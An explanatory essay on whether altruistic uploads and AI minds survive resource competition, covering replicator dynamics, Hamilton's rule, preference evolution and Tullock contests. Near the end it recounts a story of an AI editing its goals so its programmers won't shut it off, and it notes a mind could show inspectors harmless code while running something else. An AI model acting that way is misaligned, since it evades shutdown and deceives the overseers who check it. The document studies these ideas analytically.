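# Can altruists survive evolutionary competition for resources among uploaded and artificial minds?

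## The question and the basic model of selection against altruists

An upload is a software emulation of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to identify its small working units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), model how each unit responds to its neighbours, and run the whole model on a computer. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. An artificial mind is any software agent with goals, including uploads and AI systems that people design or train. Anyone with the hardware could copy such a mind, pause it, edit it or run it faster, and every copy would need computing power, energy and money to keep going.

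Suppose some uploaded and artificial minds truly care about others and give up resources to help them, while the rest look after only themselves. Would the caring minds dwindle once they all compete for the same resources? And how much does the answer depend on whether the selfish minds are also more capable?

Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that fast and cheap copying of uploads would make Darwinian selection of human values a powerful force again. Bostrom (2004) warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* that free competition among uploaded and artificial minds could remove most of what people value in life. Shulman (2010) added in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that this competition could favour families of copies whose members would die for the family's aims.

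### Why copying makes selection a live question

People already differ in how much they care about others, and they compete. Selection on those differences is slow because humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, as Bostrom notes, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Technology and institutions change much faster. But an upload's copy starts as an adult with all the skills of the original, and Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less.

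Hanson explains why somebody would probably pay for all this hardware. In his example, an upload works as a contract lawyer, and an investor offers to lend the price of a new brain and body for a copy of her. The copy would repay the loan from its wages. She accepts if she thinks the copy would still find its life worth living. Even if most lawyers refuse such offers, the few who accept keep making copies until the wage for legal work falls close to the lowest that any one able lawyer will take. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that one person.

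Shulman argues that the same process keeps adding copies until a skilled emulation's wages equal the rent on its hardware, because until then someone can profit by running another copy. An emulation that lives on wages then has nothing left after paying rent, and a rival lineage that is even modestly more productive can outbid it for hardware.

Hanson expects the winners of this process to be uploads whose choices bring the highest long-term financial return, rather than those that copy themselves as often as they can. Reckless copiers would grow in number for a while and then fall behind in both wealth and population, while minds too reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of the total. He also expects the winners to cut "frills" that don't add proportionately to productivity. Giving to strangers looks like a frill on this account, and much of the dispute about altruists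 is over whether it always is.

Values would also pass from original to copy more exactly than they pass from parent to child. Bostrom points out that an upload could check a copy against the original several times before running it. But he doubts that anyone could foresee every effect of growth, learning and enhancement on a mind's values, and Hanson also allows for some drift with age. Models of selection usually assume that offspring have the same type as their parents. For uploads, this assumption is very good at the moment of copying and weaker later.

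Little of the argument requires an emulated brain. In a talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) made the same case for any software that could replace human labour and be copied cheaply. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives the rapid advance of AI as the reason to start thinking now about a society that humans share with digital minds.

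### Acts, motives and capability

Biologists define altruism by its effects on reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour reduces its own expected number of offspring and increases that of others. The organism need not intend to help, whereas altruism in the everyday sense requires that intention.

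In the biologist's sense, an altruistic act lowers the actor's own fitness and raises someone else's. A genuine altruist is an agent that values the welfare of others for its own sake, even when doing so doesn't benefit the agent. Either can occur without the other. A selfish mind may give lavishly because generous firms attract customers, and if those customers more than repay the gift, it was not an altruistic act and the giver is not a genuine altruist. A genuine altruist may spend years on well-paid work that helps others without ever performing an altruistic act.

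This distinction limits what we can conclude from the existing literature. In the anthropology dissertation *Altruism*, Caleiro (2021) asked whether altruism is stable and scalable over the long run and concluded that it is. But Caleiro considers only acts, arguing that observers have to infer motives and that doing so can be hopelessly complex. This restriction is a reasonable way to keep a study testable, but it means the conclusion could hold in a population where helpful behaviour is common and nobody cares about anyone else.

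One number connects motives to acts. Call it the altruism weight, α: the factor by which an agent multiplies another's payoff in its own goals. It is zero for a selfish agent, positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful one. If a gift costs the giver c and brings the recipient b, an agent that attends only to these payoffs gives when

αb > c.

An agent with a weight of one half gives whenever the recipient gains more than twice what the giver loses. With a weight of one, the agent values everyone as much as itself and gives whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

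A more capable agent gets a higher return on the same resources, whether in production, fighting or planning, whatever it values. It will therefore displace less capable agents, whether they are selfish or altruistic. So a scenario in which a more capable egoist drives out a less capable altruist is no evidence about altruism, at least until we check how an egoist only as capable as the altruist would have fared.

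### Fitness and the replicator equation

Fitness here means the rate at which a type of agent increases its copies or its share of resources. When game theorists analyse human conflicts, they measure payoffs by how well an outcome satisfies the players' desires. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, instead measured payoffs by their contribution to reproductive success, which put food, injury and lost time on a single scale. By this measure, an altruist that gives away half its income has lower fitness, even if seeing others flourish is exactly what it wanted.

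The standard way to turn fitness into a forecast is the replicator equation, which Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, call the first and most important of the dynamics in evolutionary game theory. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population, fᵢ its fitness, and f̄ the average fitness of everyone, with each type counted by its share. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

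A type that does better than average gains share, a type that does worse loses it, and the speed depends on the size of the gap. If time runs in discrete periods and type i grows at the rate gᵢ while the whole population grows at ḡ, the corresponding rule is

new share = old share × (1 + gᵢ) / (1 + ḡ).

The equation depends only on relative growth rates, so altruists lose share if others grow faster, even if their own growth rate is high. It also describes populations large enough for luck to average out. With a dozen copies of each type, an accident could wipe out either one.

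A trait's fitness can depend on how common the trait is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives a classic example, Fisher's account of the sex ratio, in which whichever sex is rarer has higher fitness, so the population settles at equal numbers. The fitness of altruists can likewise depend on how many altruists there already are and on who interacts with whom, which the simplest calculation leaves out.

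### The base case

Two types of mind each hold half of all resources and earn a 10% return per period. The selfish minds reinvest everything. The altruists spend two percentage points of their return on helping beings outside the competition, such as animals or biological humans who run no copies, so their resources grow by 8%.

Each period the altruists' holdings, as a ratio to those of the selfish minds, shrink by the factor 1.08/1.10, or about 0.982. The ratio starts at 1 and has to reach 1/99 for the altruists to be down to 1% of the total. That takes

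t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 4.595 / 0.01835 ≈ 250 periods.

If a period were a human generation of 25 years, the decline would take more than 6,000 years, and few people would worry about it. If the selfish minds doubled every week, which is within the range Bostrom considers, they would grow 10% in about a day, and the decline would take about eight months.

If the selfish rival is also more capable and grows by 15%, the same formula, with 1.15 in place of 1.10, gives about 73 periods. Altruism alone doesn't explain this decline, because a selfish agent that grows by 10% also loses to a rival that grows by 15%, and its share falls from half to 1% in about 103 periods.

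| Declining type | Its growth | Rival's growth | Periods from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist, equally capable rival | 8% | 10% | 250 |
| Selfish, more capable rival | 10% | 15% | 103 |
| Altruist, more capable rival | 8% | 15% | 73 |

So the altruist's kindness brings its end forward by 30 periods out of 103. A cleaner way to divide the responsibility uses the logarithms, because they measure how fast the ratio moves each period and they add up:

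ln(1.15/1.08) = ln(1.15/1.10) + ln(1.10/1.08), or 0.0628 = 0.0445 + 0.0183.

On this reckoning capability accounts for about 71% of the speed of the decline and altruism for about 29%.

The decline can be divided between altruism and capability in more than one way. The split above measures how much giving slows growth at the altruist's own level of ability. One could instead raise the altruist to the rival's ability first and then measure the remaining gap. If the altruist still gave away a fifth of its returns, it would earn 15% and grow by 12%, and its share would take about 174 periods to fall to 1%. Altruism would then account for about 42% of the decline. Capability accounts for the larger part under both methods.

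An altruist can outgrow a selfish rival if it is more able. If the rival earns 10%, a mind that gives away a fifth of its returns keeps pace by earning 12.5% and pulls ahead by earning more. This advantage lasts only as long as the lead in ability. Shulman expects lineages to improve their minds by experiment, teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways and building the next generation from the best. Some of the methods would suit only the lineage that found them, which could then build up a lead. Others would also work on unrelated minds, and once those spread, abilities would even out but altruists would still grow more slowly because of what they give away. The base case, which assumes equal ability, is therefore the main long-run concern, even if it describes few actual contests.

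Bostrom distinguishes two ways a type can be outcompeted. It may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with a steadily smaller fraction of the world's wealth. The altruists in the base case face only the second outcome as long as growth continues. After 250 periods their share has fallen to 1%, but they own over 200 million times what they started with. Real resources cannot grow that fast for long. Bostrom points out that even expansion into space at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying is exponential. If total resources are fixed, the same fitness gap shrinks the altruists' actual holdings by about 0.9% a period at first and about 1.8% towards the end, and a mind that cannot pay for its hardware stops running.

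### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The base case starts with the two types at equal strength. To check whether altruists would be safe if they instead started with the world to themselves, we can use the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative that enters the population. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in a 1973 paper on animal conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith credited the underlying idea to an unpublished manuscript by Price.

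Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an agent that plays I against one that plays J. In Maynard Smith's definition, I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare newcomer playing J meets almost nobody except players of I, so the first line compares how well the two strategies do against I. If they tie, the second line requires strategy I to do better against J than J does against itself.

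We can apply this to giving. Agents meet in pairs. An altruist (A) gives up c to provide its partner with a benefit b, where b is larger than c, while a selfish agent (S) gives nothing. Two selfish agents get zero each, and an altruist among selfish agents gets −c, so selfishness is an ESS. Two altruists get b − c each, but a selfish agent among altruists gets the full b, so altruism is not an ESS. A world of altruists grows faster than a world of selfish agents, but one selfish mutant is enough to start its decline. Owning everything at the outset only delays the altruists' decline.

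This result depends on the game, though. In the conflicts that Maynard Smith and Price studied, animals could fight in a harmless ritual way or escalate and risk injury. The stable strategy was to fight harmlessly and escalate only in reply, because a mutant that escalated too readily in such a population got hurt more often than the rest. Selection on individuals, rather than for the good of the species, sustained restraint there. Maynard Smith also pointed out that a game can have more than one ESS, and the starting mix of strategies then determines which one the population reaches. For uploads, this could give a few founders great influence. Hanson thinks that, under some conditions, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the niches for labour.

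### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Selfish players won the giving game because altruists were no more likely than anyone else to be paired with an altruist. The result can change when they are more likely to be.

Let p be the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, and q the chance that a selfish agent's partner is one. Both types grow at some basic rate w. Altruists pay c in every meeting and receive b in a fraction p of them; selfish agents pay nothing and receive b in a fraction q. Their growth rates are

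altruists: w − c + pb
selfish agents: w + qb.

Altruists gain share when the first is larger, that is, when (p − q)b > c. The difference p − q is the assortment, the extent to which agents meet their own type more often than chance would give. Call it r, and the condition is

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964 with r as genetic relatedness. Relatives are the obvious case because they tend to carry the same genes, but the rule doesn't require family ties. In *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton's rule*, Birch describes r as how genetically similar two organisms are compared with two picked at random from the population. The blog post *2. Relatedness and altruism* gives the general requirement that the benefits must go to recipients who are more likely than average to carry the genes for altruism. The same algebra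 applies to software if we replace genes with values or code.

As in the base case, the basic growth rate is 10% and giving lowers an altruist's growth by 2 points, but each gift now goes to another competing mind and raises its growth by 6 points. Under the rule, altruists gain share only if r is above one third. If r is 0.5 and the two types start with equal shares, an altruist has a three in four chance of having an altruist as a partner, while a selfish agent has a one in four chance. Altruists then grow by 12.5% and selfish agents by 11.5%. The gap stays at one point as the shares change, so the selfish minds, rather than the altruists, now fall from half to 1% in about 520 periods.

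Each giver still loses 2 points per gift and gets nothing back for it. Altruists score higher on average because they receive more gifts than the selfish do. Altruists therefore don't always lose, even in a model with no reputations, punishment or foresight, but they do lose when r is below c/b.

An agent with altruism weight α gives when αb > c, while giving makes its type more common when rb > c. If α equals r, the agent gives in exactly the cases where giving spreads its type, so caring about others doesn't put its lineage at a disadvantage. If r is one half and α is one, the agent also makes gifts worth between one and two times their cost, and those make its type less common. A purely selfish agent in the same population passes up gifts that would have spread its type. In this game, selection therefore works against altruism only when α exceeds r, and only to the extent that the higher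 weight leads the agent to make gifts it would otherwise have kept.

Assortment does not always save altruists, for two reasons. First, it can make up for what they lose by giving, but it may not also make up for a rival's greater capability. If the selfish rival earns 15%, even altruists who dealt only with one another would grow by 10 − 2 + 6 = 14% and still lose. The second, more basic problem is that assortment depends on whom altruists want to help. Copies of one mind share its values, so a mind that helps mainly its own copies has an r close to one. Shulman's self-sacrificing families of copies are the extreme case. Assortment gives the least protection to impartial altruists, who choose recipients by need. If they help strangers at random, their r is zero, and if they help beings outside the competition, as in the base case, no altruist competitor gets any of the benefit.

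### What the base case assumes

The figure of 250 periods depends on assumptions that may or may not hold for digital minds:

- Agents meet at random, so r is zero, and they meet as strangers with no memory of earlier dealings.
- Altruists give in every period out of that period's returns. None of them invests the money first in order to give later.
- Nobody steals or fights, and nobody spends anything on protection. Bostrom doubts that property rights would always hold, and where they failed he would expect resources to flow, on balance, towards the more productive side.
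- The rules are fixed. No government or coalition taxes selfish minds, subsidises altruists or limits copying, although Bostrom stresses that social institutions partly define which types are fit in the first place.
- Motives are hidden. Nobody can tell an altruist from an egoist beforehand, so nobody offers the altruist better terms for being one, and nobody seeks it out as an easy mark.

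## When caring about others pays because others can see it

In the base case, nobody can tell an altruist from an egoist before dealing with it. That may not hold for software, because an artificial mind's goals depend on code that another mind could inspect. Agents that know what a partner cares about may treat that partner differently. If they treat altruists better, and altruists gain more from this than they give up by being generous, caring about others raises altruists' fitness, even if they meet their partners at random.

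### The indirect evolutionary approach

Economists study this case with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent has fixed goals, for example a particular altruism weight.
2. Two agents meet and learn each other's goals. Each picks the action that best serves its own goals, given what the other will do.
3. The two actions together determine each agent's material payoff.
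4. Types with higher average material payoffs spread.

Here, an agent's goals affect its fitness by changing both what the agent does and how its partners respond. The giving game in the last section excluded the second effect.

Helmut Bester and Werner Güth used this approach in their 1998 paper *Is Altruism Evolutionarily Stable?* A Japanese review by 鵜野, in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, works through their proofs. It also shows that when selection acts directly on actions in the same game, only the action a selfish agent would choose survives. Altruism can survive only if selection acts on goals and partners can react to those goals.

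### How much altruism is stable

In Bester and Güth's game, agent 1 chooses an effort x, agent 2 chooses an effort y, and their material payoffs are

U₁ = x(ky + m − x)
U₂ = y(kx + m − y).

Here m is positive and k lies between −1 and 1. On one reading, x(ky + m) is what agent 1 produces and x² is what its effort uses up. If k is positive, each agent's work makes the other's more productive.

An agent with altruism weight α maximises U₁ + αU₂. For a given y, its best effort is

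x = [m + k(1 + α)y] / 2.

A partner with weight β reasons the same way, so when agent 1 raises its effort by one unit, the partner changes its own by k(1 + β)/2.

Now let agent 1's weight change slightly, so that it works a little harder. Its own material payoff changes for two reasons. At the effort it has chosen, one more unit directly adds −αky, because an altruist already works harder than is good for it. But the partner reacts, and each unit of the partner's effort is worth kx to agent 1. Together, one more unit of effort adds

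−αky + kx · k(1 + β)/2.

At a stable weight this sum is zero, since otherwise a slightly more or less altruistic mutant would do better. If everyone has the same weight, then β = α and x = y, and the condition becomes

α = k(1 + α)/2, so α = k/(2 − k).

The middle expression, k(1 + α)/2, is the partner's rate of response, so the stable altruism weight equals the share of an agent's extra effort that its partner matches. At k = 0.5, the weight is one third. The partner's responsiveness determines the weight that selection favours here, as assortment did in the last section.

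We can see how altruists spread by comparing them with selfish agents when k = 0.5, m = 30 and the altruists' weight is one third.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's effort | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 20.0 | 400.0 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 21.8 | 401.7 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 20.5 | 418.4 |
| Altruist | Altruist | 22.5 | 421.9 |

Whether a type spreads depends on its average payoff over all its meetings, so altruists can spread even though an egoist earns more than an altruist when the two meet (418.4 against 401.7). A rare altruist in a selfish population almost always meets egoists and earns 401.7, while the egoists mostly meet each other and earn 400. A rare egoist among altruists earns 418.4, while the altruists mostly meet each other and earn 421.9. Altruists can therefore invade a selfish population and resist invasion by egoists.

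The advantage is small, and too much altruism destroys it. In this example, any weight up to about 0.52 does better than selfishness in a selfish population. A mind with a weight of one earns only 385.7 in that population. A whole population of such minds would earn 450 each, the most they could all earn, but a selfish newcomer among them would earn 459.

### Why some games reward spite

Economists call efforts strategic complements when more effort by one agent makes more effort worthwhile for the other, and strategic substitutes when it makes less effort worthwhile. In Bester and Güth's game, efforts are complements if k is positive and substitutes if k is negative.

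When k is negative, each agent's effort harms the other. An altruist therefore holds back, which lowers its own payoff, and its partner responds by expanding, which lowers it further. A spiteful agent can gain by expanding, because its partner then retreats. At k = −0.5, the formula gives a weight of −0.2 on the partner's payoff. With m = 30, a spiteful mutant paired with a selfish agent earns 144.6, while selfish agents paired with each other earn 144. Once everyone is spiteful, they all earn 140.6.

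Bester and Güth didn't find this because they allowed only weights from zero to one, and within that range selfishness is stable for every negative k. Bolle's *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (2000) replied to them by asking about envy and malevolence as well. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton report in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that Bolle and Alex Possajennikov (also in 2000) extended the model to explain stable spite where agents harm each other.

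鵜野 explains that part of Bester and Güth's result holds for much more general payoffs: within their range of weights, altruism can be stable only with strategic complements, and selfishness only with substitutes. Whether visible altruism helps an uploaded mind therefore depends on the kind of work it does. Minds on a joint project, where each one's work raises the value of the other's, face strategic complements. Minds that draw on the same limited stock of energy or hardware may well face substitutes. An economy would contain both kinds of dealings, so a mind that gave others' interests the same weight in all of them would do well in some and badly in others.

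Even stable altruism may harm third parties. Bester and Güth's equations also describe two firms that set prices for similar products. When one firm raises its price, the other's most profitable price also rises, so selection favours firms that care about each other's profits. These firms charge their customers more.

### When nobody can see the motives

Both comparisons reverse when motives are hidden. If the altruists in the table can't read a newcomer's motives, they expect another altruist and put in 22.5. A selfish newcomer puts in 20.6 and earns 425.4, more than the 421.9 the altruists earn from each other. A hidden altruist in a selfish population works harder than its neighbours, gets no response, and earns 397.2 against their 400.

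If a partner reads an agent's motives only half the time, and the agent knows when, the stable weight in this example is about 0.15, a little under half its value under full visibility.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied the effect of visibility when agents can have any preferences. If agents see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which means roughly that agents earn as much as the game allows when both act alike. If they can't see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where neither agent could earn more by changing only its own action. For the one-off giving game, these results point to giving when preferences are visible and keeping when they are hidden.

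The first result seems to clash with Bester and Güth, whose stable altruists earn 421.9 when 450 is possible. The results differ because Bester and Güth let mutants vary only in their altruism weight. If mutants can have any preferences, one could treat the residents exactly as they treat each other, recognise its own kind, and put in the efficient effort of 30 with them. It would earn as much as the residents when matched with residents, and more when matched with its own kind. The economist Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion in 1990, and it became known as the secret handshake. But agents that act efficiently need not be altruists, since they could simply like to match cooperation and punish everything else.

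Dekel and colleagues found that some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are hidden can become unstable once agents have even an arbitrarily small chance of seeing each other's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo 2017) shows that this result holds when a rare signal reveals preferences fully, but that the outcomes stay stable when the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it. Among digital minds, an occasional reliable reading of a partner's code could therefore destabilize inefficient outcomes that constant vague impressions of its character could not.

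*Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-Player Games* (Tu and Juang, 2018) assumes that agents can see each other's preferences and lets several new types enter at once, as would happen if developers released many edited versions of a mind at the same time. The more types enter together, the more efficient the existing outcome has to be to withstand them. Stability is also harder to achieve in larger groups. When more than two agents play at a time, some can deviate together without being worse off, so even a highly efficient equilibrium can fail.

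### Moral agents and altruists

Altruists can survive even when their motives are hidden, if similar agents meet often enough. In their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude that selection favours purely selfish agents only if motives are private and the population is large and well mixed.

In an earlier paper, from 2013, the same two economists asked which motives survive when agents can't see each other's goals but there is some assortment. Their answer was an agent they called *Homo moralis*, which maximises

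(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the agent's material payoff when it does x and its partner does y. The second term uses the payoff the agent would get if its partner also did x, and κ is the weight the agent gives to that hypothetical payoff. Alger and Weibull proved that, under certain conditions, an agent whose κ equals the assortment r is stable against every type that behaves differently. They named this agent *Homo hamiltonensis*, after Hamilton.

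In the giving game, such an agent gives when κb > c. This is the altruist's condition with κ in place of α, so the two behave identically when their weights are equal. They can behave differently when one contribution makes another redundant. If only the larger of two contributions counts, a moral agent considers what would happen if both contributed, while an altruist considers what its own contribution adds to its partner's. Alger and Weibull's theorem suggests that the moral agent would outcompete the altruist wherever their behavior differs.

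Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that it wouldn't. They studied a game in which two agents fund a shared good and each agent's payoff falls by the square of its own contribution. In some versions, moral agents have no equilibrium in which both contribute the same fixed amount, which is the only kind the 2013 model allows. The definition of stability requires residents to outperform newcomers in every equilibrium, so if there are no equilibria, *Homo hamiltonensis* meets this requirement without any comparison of payoffs.

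Akdeniz and colleagues tried to close this loophole by letting agents randomise. There are two ways to extend the moral agent's goals to random choices. With the first, moral agents and altruists sometimes behave differently, but whenever they do, altruists earn more and can invade. With the second, altruists can't invade, but every equilibrium among moral agents is also an equilibrium among altruists, so the contrast nearly disappears. Letting the two partners take different roles led to the same two outcomes.

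This objection seems to me too strong to ignore for anyone who expects moral rules to replace care for others. The theorem still holds, but it does not show that selection favors moral agents over altruists. When motives are hidden, an altruist who gives others' welfare a weight equal to the assortment remains a serious candidate. But if agents meet at random, assortment is zero, and so is that weight.

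### Faking the motives

If altruists receive better treatment, egoists have a reason to look like them. Most early models assumed that agents could see each other's preferences. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) instead lets the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences.

Each agent in the model has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels require more resources. When two agents of different levels meet at random, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees its partner's preferences perfectly and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If it fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's preferences.

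Heller and Mohlin found that in almost all games, any stable population must act efficiently in every meeting. Under mild further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable when the most an agent could gain by deviating alone is less than the effective cost of deception. This cost is the smallest result of dividing each level's extra cost by its chance of deceiving an agent of the lowest level.

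For example, suppose cheating gains an agent 3 units of resources, and the least demanding way of deceiving others uses 2 units and works half the time. Each successful deception then takes 2/0.5 = 4 units on average, which is more than cheating gains, so cooperation is stable. If better deception raises the success rate to 80%, the average falls to 2.5 units, which is less than the gain, and cooperation can be undermined. There may then be no stable population, because an inefficient one isn't stable either.

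In this model, a more capable selfish mind threatens altruists even if it is no more productive, because a mind that plans better may also deceive better. Heller and Mohlin assume that equally sophisticated agents always see through each other. It is unclear whether this would hold for digital minds. A mind might show an inspector harmless code while running something else, and then even its equals would have to guess what it was running. But an inspector who controls the hardware could check which code is running, which nobody can do with a human brain.

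### Choosing whom to deal with

Agents that can see each other's motives may also use them to choose partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) models agents who can leave a partner whenever they and someone else could both do better together.

Purely selfish agents can lose in this setting because they may get stuck in inefficient behaviour. Agents with an altruism weight of one have a different weakness. Suppose a pair can produce 10 units and split them either 5–5 or 8–2. An agent with a weight of one is indifferent between the two splits because the total is the same, so it has no reason to leave a partner that always takes 8, and its type falls behind. Intermediate weights don't solve the problem in general either. Wang and Wu say that for every fixed mixture of selfishness and concern for the joint payoff, there is some game in which that mixture loses.

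Two other types can prevail when motives are visible. One insists on efficient play and, within that limit, maximises its own payoff. Two such agents can leave bad partners, find each other and share equally. The other type, which Wang and Wu call parochial, cares only about dealings with its own kind, where it maximises the joint payoff.

If motives are hidden, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. An agent of the first type that considers leaving a bad partner has to worry that the new one will be an impostor who treats it worse. This risk doesn't deter a parochial agent, because it gets nothing it values from dealing with other types. Parochial agents keep looking for each other and end up in groups of their own.

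This is discouraging for impartial altruists, because the type that survives best when motives are hidden is generous inside its group and indifferent to everyone else. But Wang and Wu assume that changing partners is free and that agents can choose from a large population. If a few large firms employed most digital minds and assigned them their partners, this sorting might never happen.

### Minds that rewrite their own goals

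In these models goals change only because some types outgrow others. An artificial mind might rewrite its goals in an afternoon. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, name three conditions under which it would usually want to:

- It expects to do better, as measured by its present goals, if it changes them.
- It cares how other agents will deal with it.
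- Others can at least partly observe its goals.

The main example is a promise. A mind wants Alice to be nice and promises her a reward if she is. Once she has been nice, the mind has no reason to give her the reward, and because Alice foresees this, she isn't nice. If the mind visibly edits itself so that it hates breaking its word, Alice can trust it, and the mind is better off by its old goals.

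鵜野 reports that Bester and Güth discussed a similar idea from the economist Julio Rotemberg, in which selfish agents first choose whether to become altruists and then act on the preferences they have chosen. Bester and Güth found this less attractive than letting preferences evolve. That seems right for humans, because people can't decide to love their colleagues, but a mind with access to its own code perhaps could.

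But a mind can edit itself to win trust without becoming altruistic. Alice needs a partner that keeps its promises, and a mind can do that without caring how she fares. Miller and colleagues also point out that others will trust a mind's good reputation less if the mind can later rewrite itself.

How far these edits go depends on the competition. If one mind is far more powerful than all the others, it has no reason to edit its goals to please them. If it faces a few strong rivals, it will probably make some changes. In a crowd of equals where slightly worse results mean extinction, Miller and colleagues expect each mind to keep trading away parts of its original goals until nearly all minds share one set of goals optimised for survival. They argue this through a story and informal reasoning, not a formal model. An altruist's original concern for others would be as likely to be traded away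 as any other goal.

A simulation gives a more hopeful picture of agents that choose their own motives. *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (Sandberg and Fabiano, 2017) models hypothetical drugs that let people change how much they value their own and others' benefits. A hundred agents played two-person games with random partners for 5,000 rounds. After each round, agents moved their values towards those of agents that seemed more satisfied.

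When material failure had no consequences, populations of agents that started with random values and played random games ended up in one of two states. In one, agents wanted good outcomes for themselves and others. In the other, they wanted bad outcomes for everyone, including themselves, and were very satisfied with the results. When Sandberg and Fabiano removed the 5% of agents with the lowest material payoffs in each round, the destructive state almost always broke up, leaving only the prosocial one stable.

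They replaced the removed agents with "typical human" ones, who are mostly somewhere between selfish and prosocial, and this steady inflow could have produced the result by itself. But when they used copies of random agents instead, the results were very similar, with somewhat more variety. A more serious limit is that selection was mild. Agents above the bottom 5% gained nothing from being richer, so a selfish agent that earned slightly more than a prosocial one had no advantage in numbers, though it would have had one under the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting whatever the other does, the population alternated between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting.

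### Is altruism still genuine if it spread because it paid?

An agent is a genuine altruist if it cares about others even when this doesn't benefit it, regardless of how it came to care. Parents' love for their children presumably spread because it helped genes survive, but few people would call it fake for that reason.

The altruists in Bester and Güth's game pass this test on a small scale. When two of them work together, either could cut its effort from 22.5 to 20.6 and, if its partner didn't react, earn 425.4 instead of 421.9. Neither does, because each cares about what its partner would lose. The mechanism depends on this restraint, as partners respond to an altruist's goals because those goals determine what it will do.

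In the story by Miller and colleagues, a mind that wants only paperclips edits itself to care about humanity so that its programmers won't switch it off. When it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to, because it genuinely cares about them. It still worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will restore the old goals, which would end its altruism.

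The harder problem is that this altruism may not extend beyond a mind's partners. In Bester and Güth's derivation, the whole benefit of caring comes from the partner's response. Animals, or humans too poor to trade with digital minds, can't respond in a way that raises the altruist's payoff, so this mechanism favors giving their welfare zero weight. They would benefit only if a mind's concern for its partners spilled over to others, or if its partners rewarded it for being kind in general.

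An impartial altruist that can edit itself must therefore choose whether to care less about its competitors in order to earn more. In the example, a mind with a weight of one earns 385.7 among egoists and could earn 401.7 by visibly lowering its weight for them to one third. The altruist would gain 16 and its partner would lose about 41, so the edit makes sense by the altruist's own standards only if it can do over two and a half times as much good with each unit as its partner would. A mind that spends its income on relieving severe suffering might well meet that condition. It could make the edit without caring any less about those who suffer, but whatever it spent on helping them would still be unavailable for its own growth.

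## Contests over a fixed prize: altruism, selfishness and spite

Two minds on a joint project can both end up richer because they care about each other. When they compete for the same rack of servers, one mind's gain is the other's loss, and neither can recover what it spends trying to win. Economists call this a contest. The spending might go on lobbying an official who allocates energy, on a lawsuit, or on an attack on the rival's systems. Here the prize is fixed, and nobody can produce something instead of competing.

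### How effort turns into winnings

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study people who spend money to win a favour from government. If two agents spend x and y, the first one's chance of winning is

p = xᵈ / (xᵈ + yᵈ).

A formula like this, which turns spending into a chance of winning or a share of the prize, is called a contest success function. Its exponent, d, is called its decisiveness. An agent that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times in three when d is 1 and four times in five when d is 2. As d grows without limit, the higher spender's chance of winning approaches certainty.

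Let d be 1, so that everything is measured in shares of the prize. The first agent's material payoff is then p − x. If it has altruism weight α, it maximises this plus α times its rival's payoff. Because any increase in its chance of winning is an equal loss for its rival, an altruist values that increase at only 1 − α and competes like a selfish agent playing for a smaller prize. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) points out that caring about the rival has the same effect as multiplying one's own chance of winning by 1 − α.

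Each agent raises its effort until one more unit of spending buys exactly one unit of value. If the rival's weight is β, this means

(1 − α) y / (x + y)² = 1
(1 − β) x / (x + y)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = (1 − α)/(1 − β), and so

p = (1 − α) / [(1 − α) + (1 − β)].

The first agent spends (1 − α)p(1 − p), which leaves it a material payoff of

p[p + α(1 − p)].

For a weight of one half against a weight of zero, the results are:

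| Agent | Rival | Chance of winning | Spending | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Altruist | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
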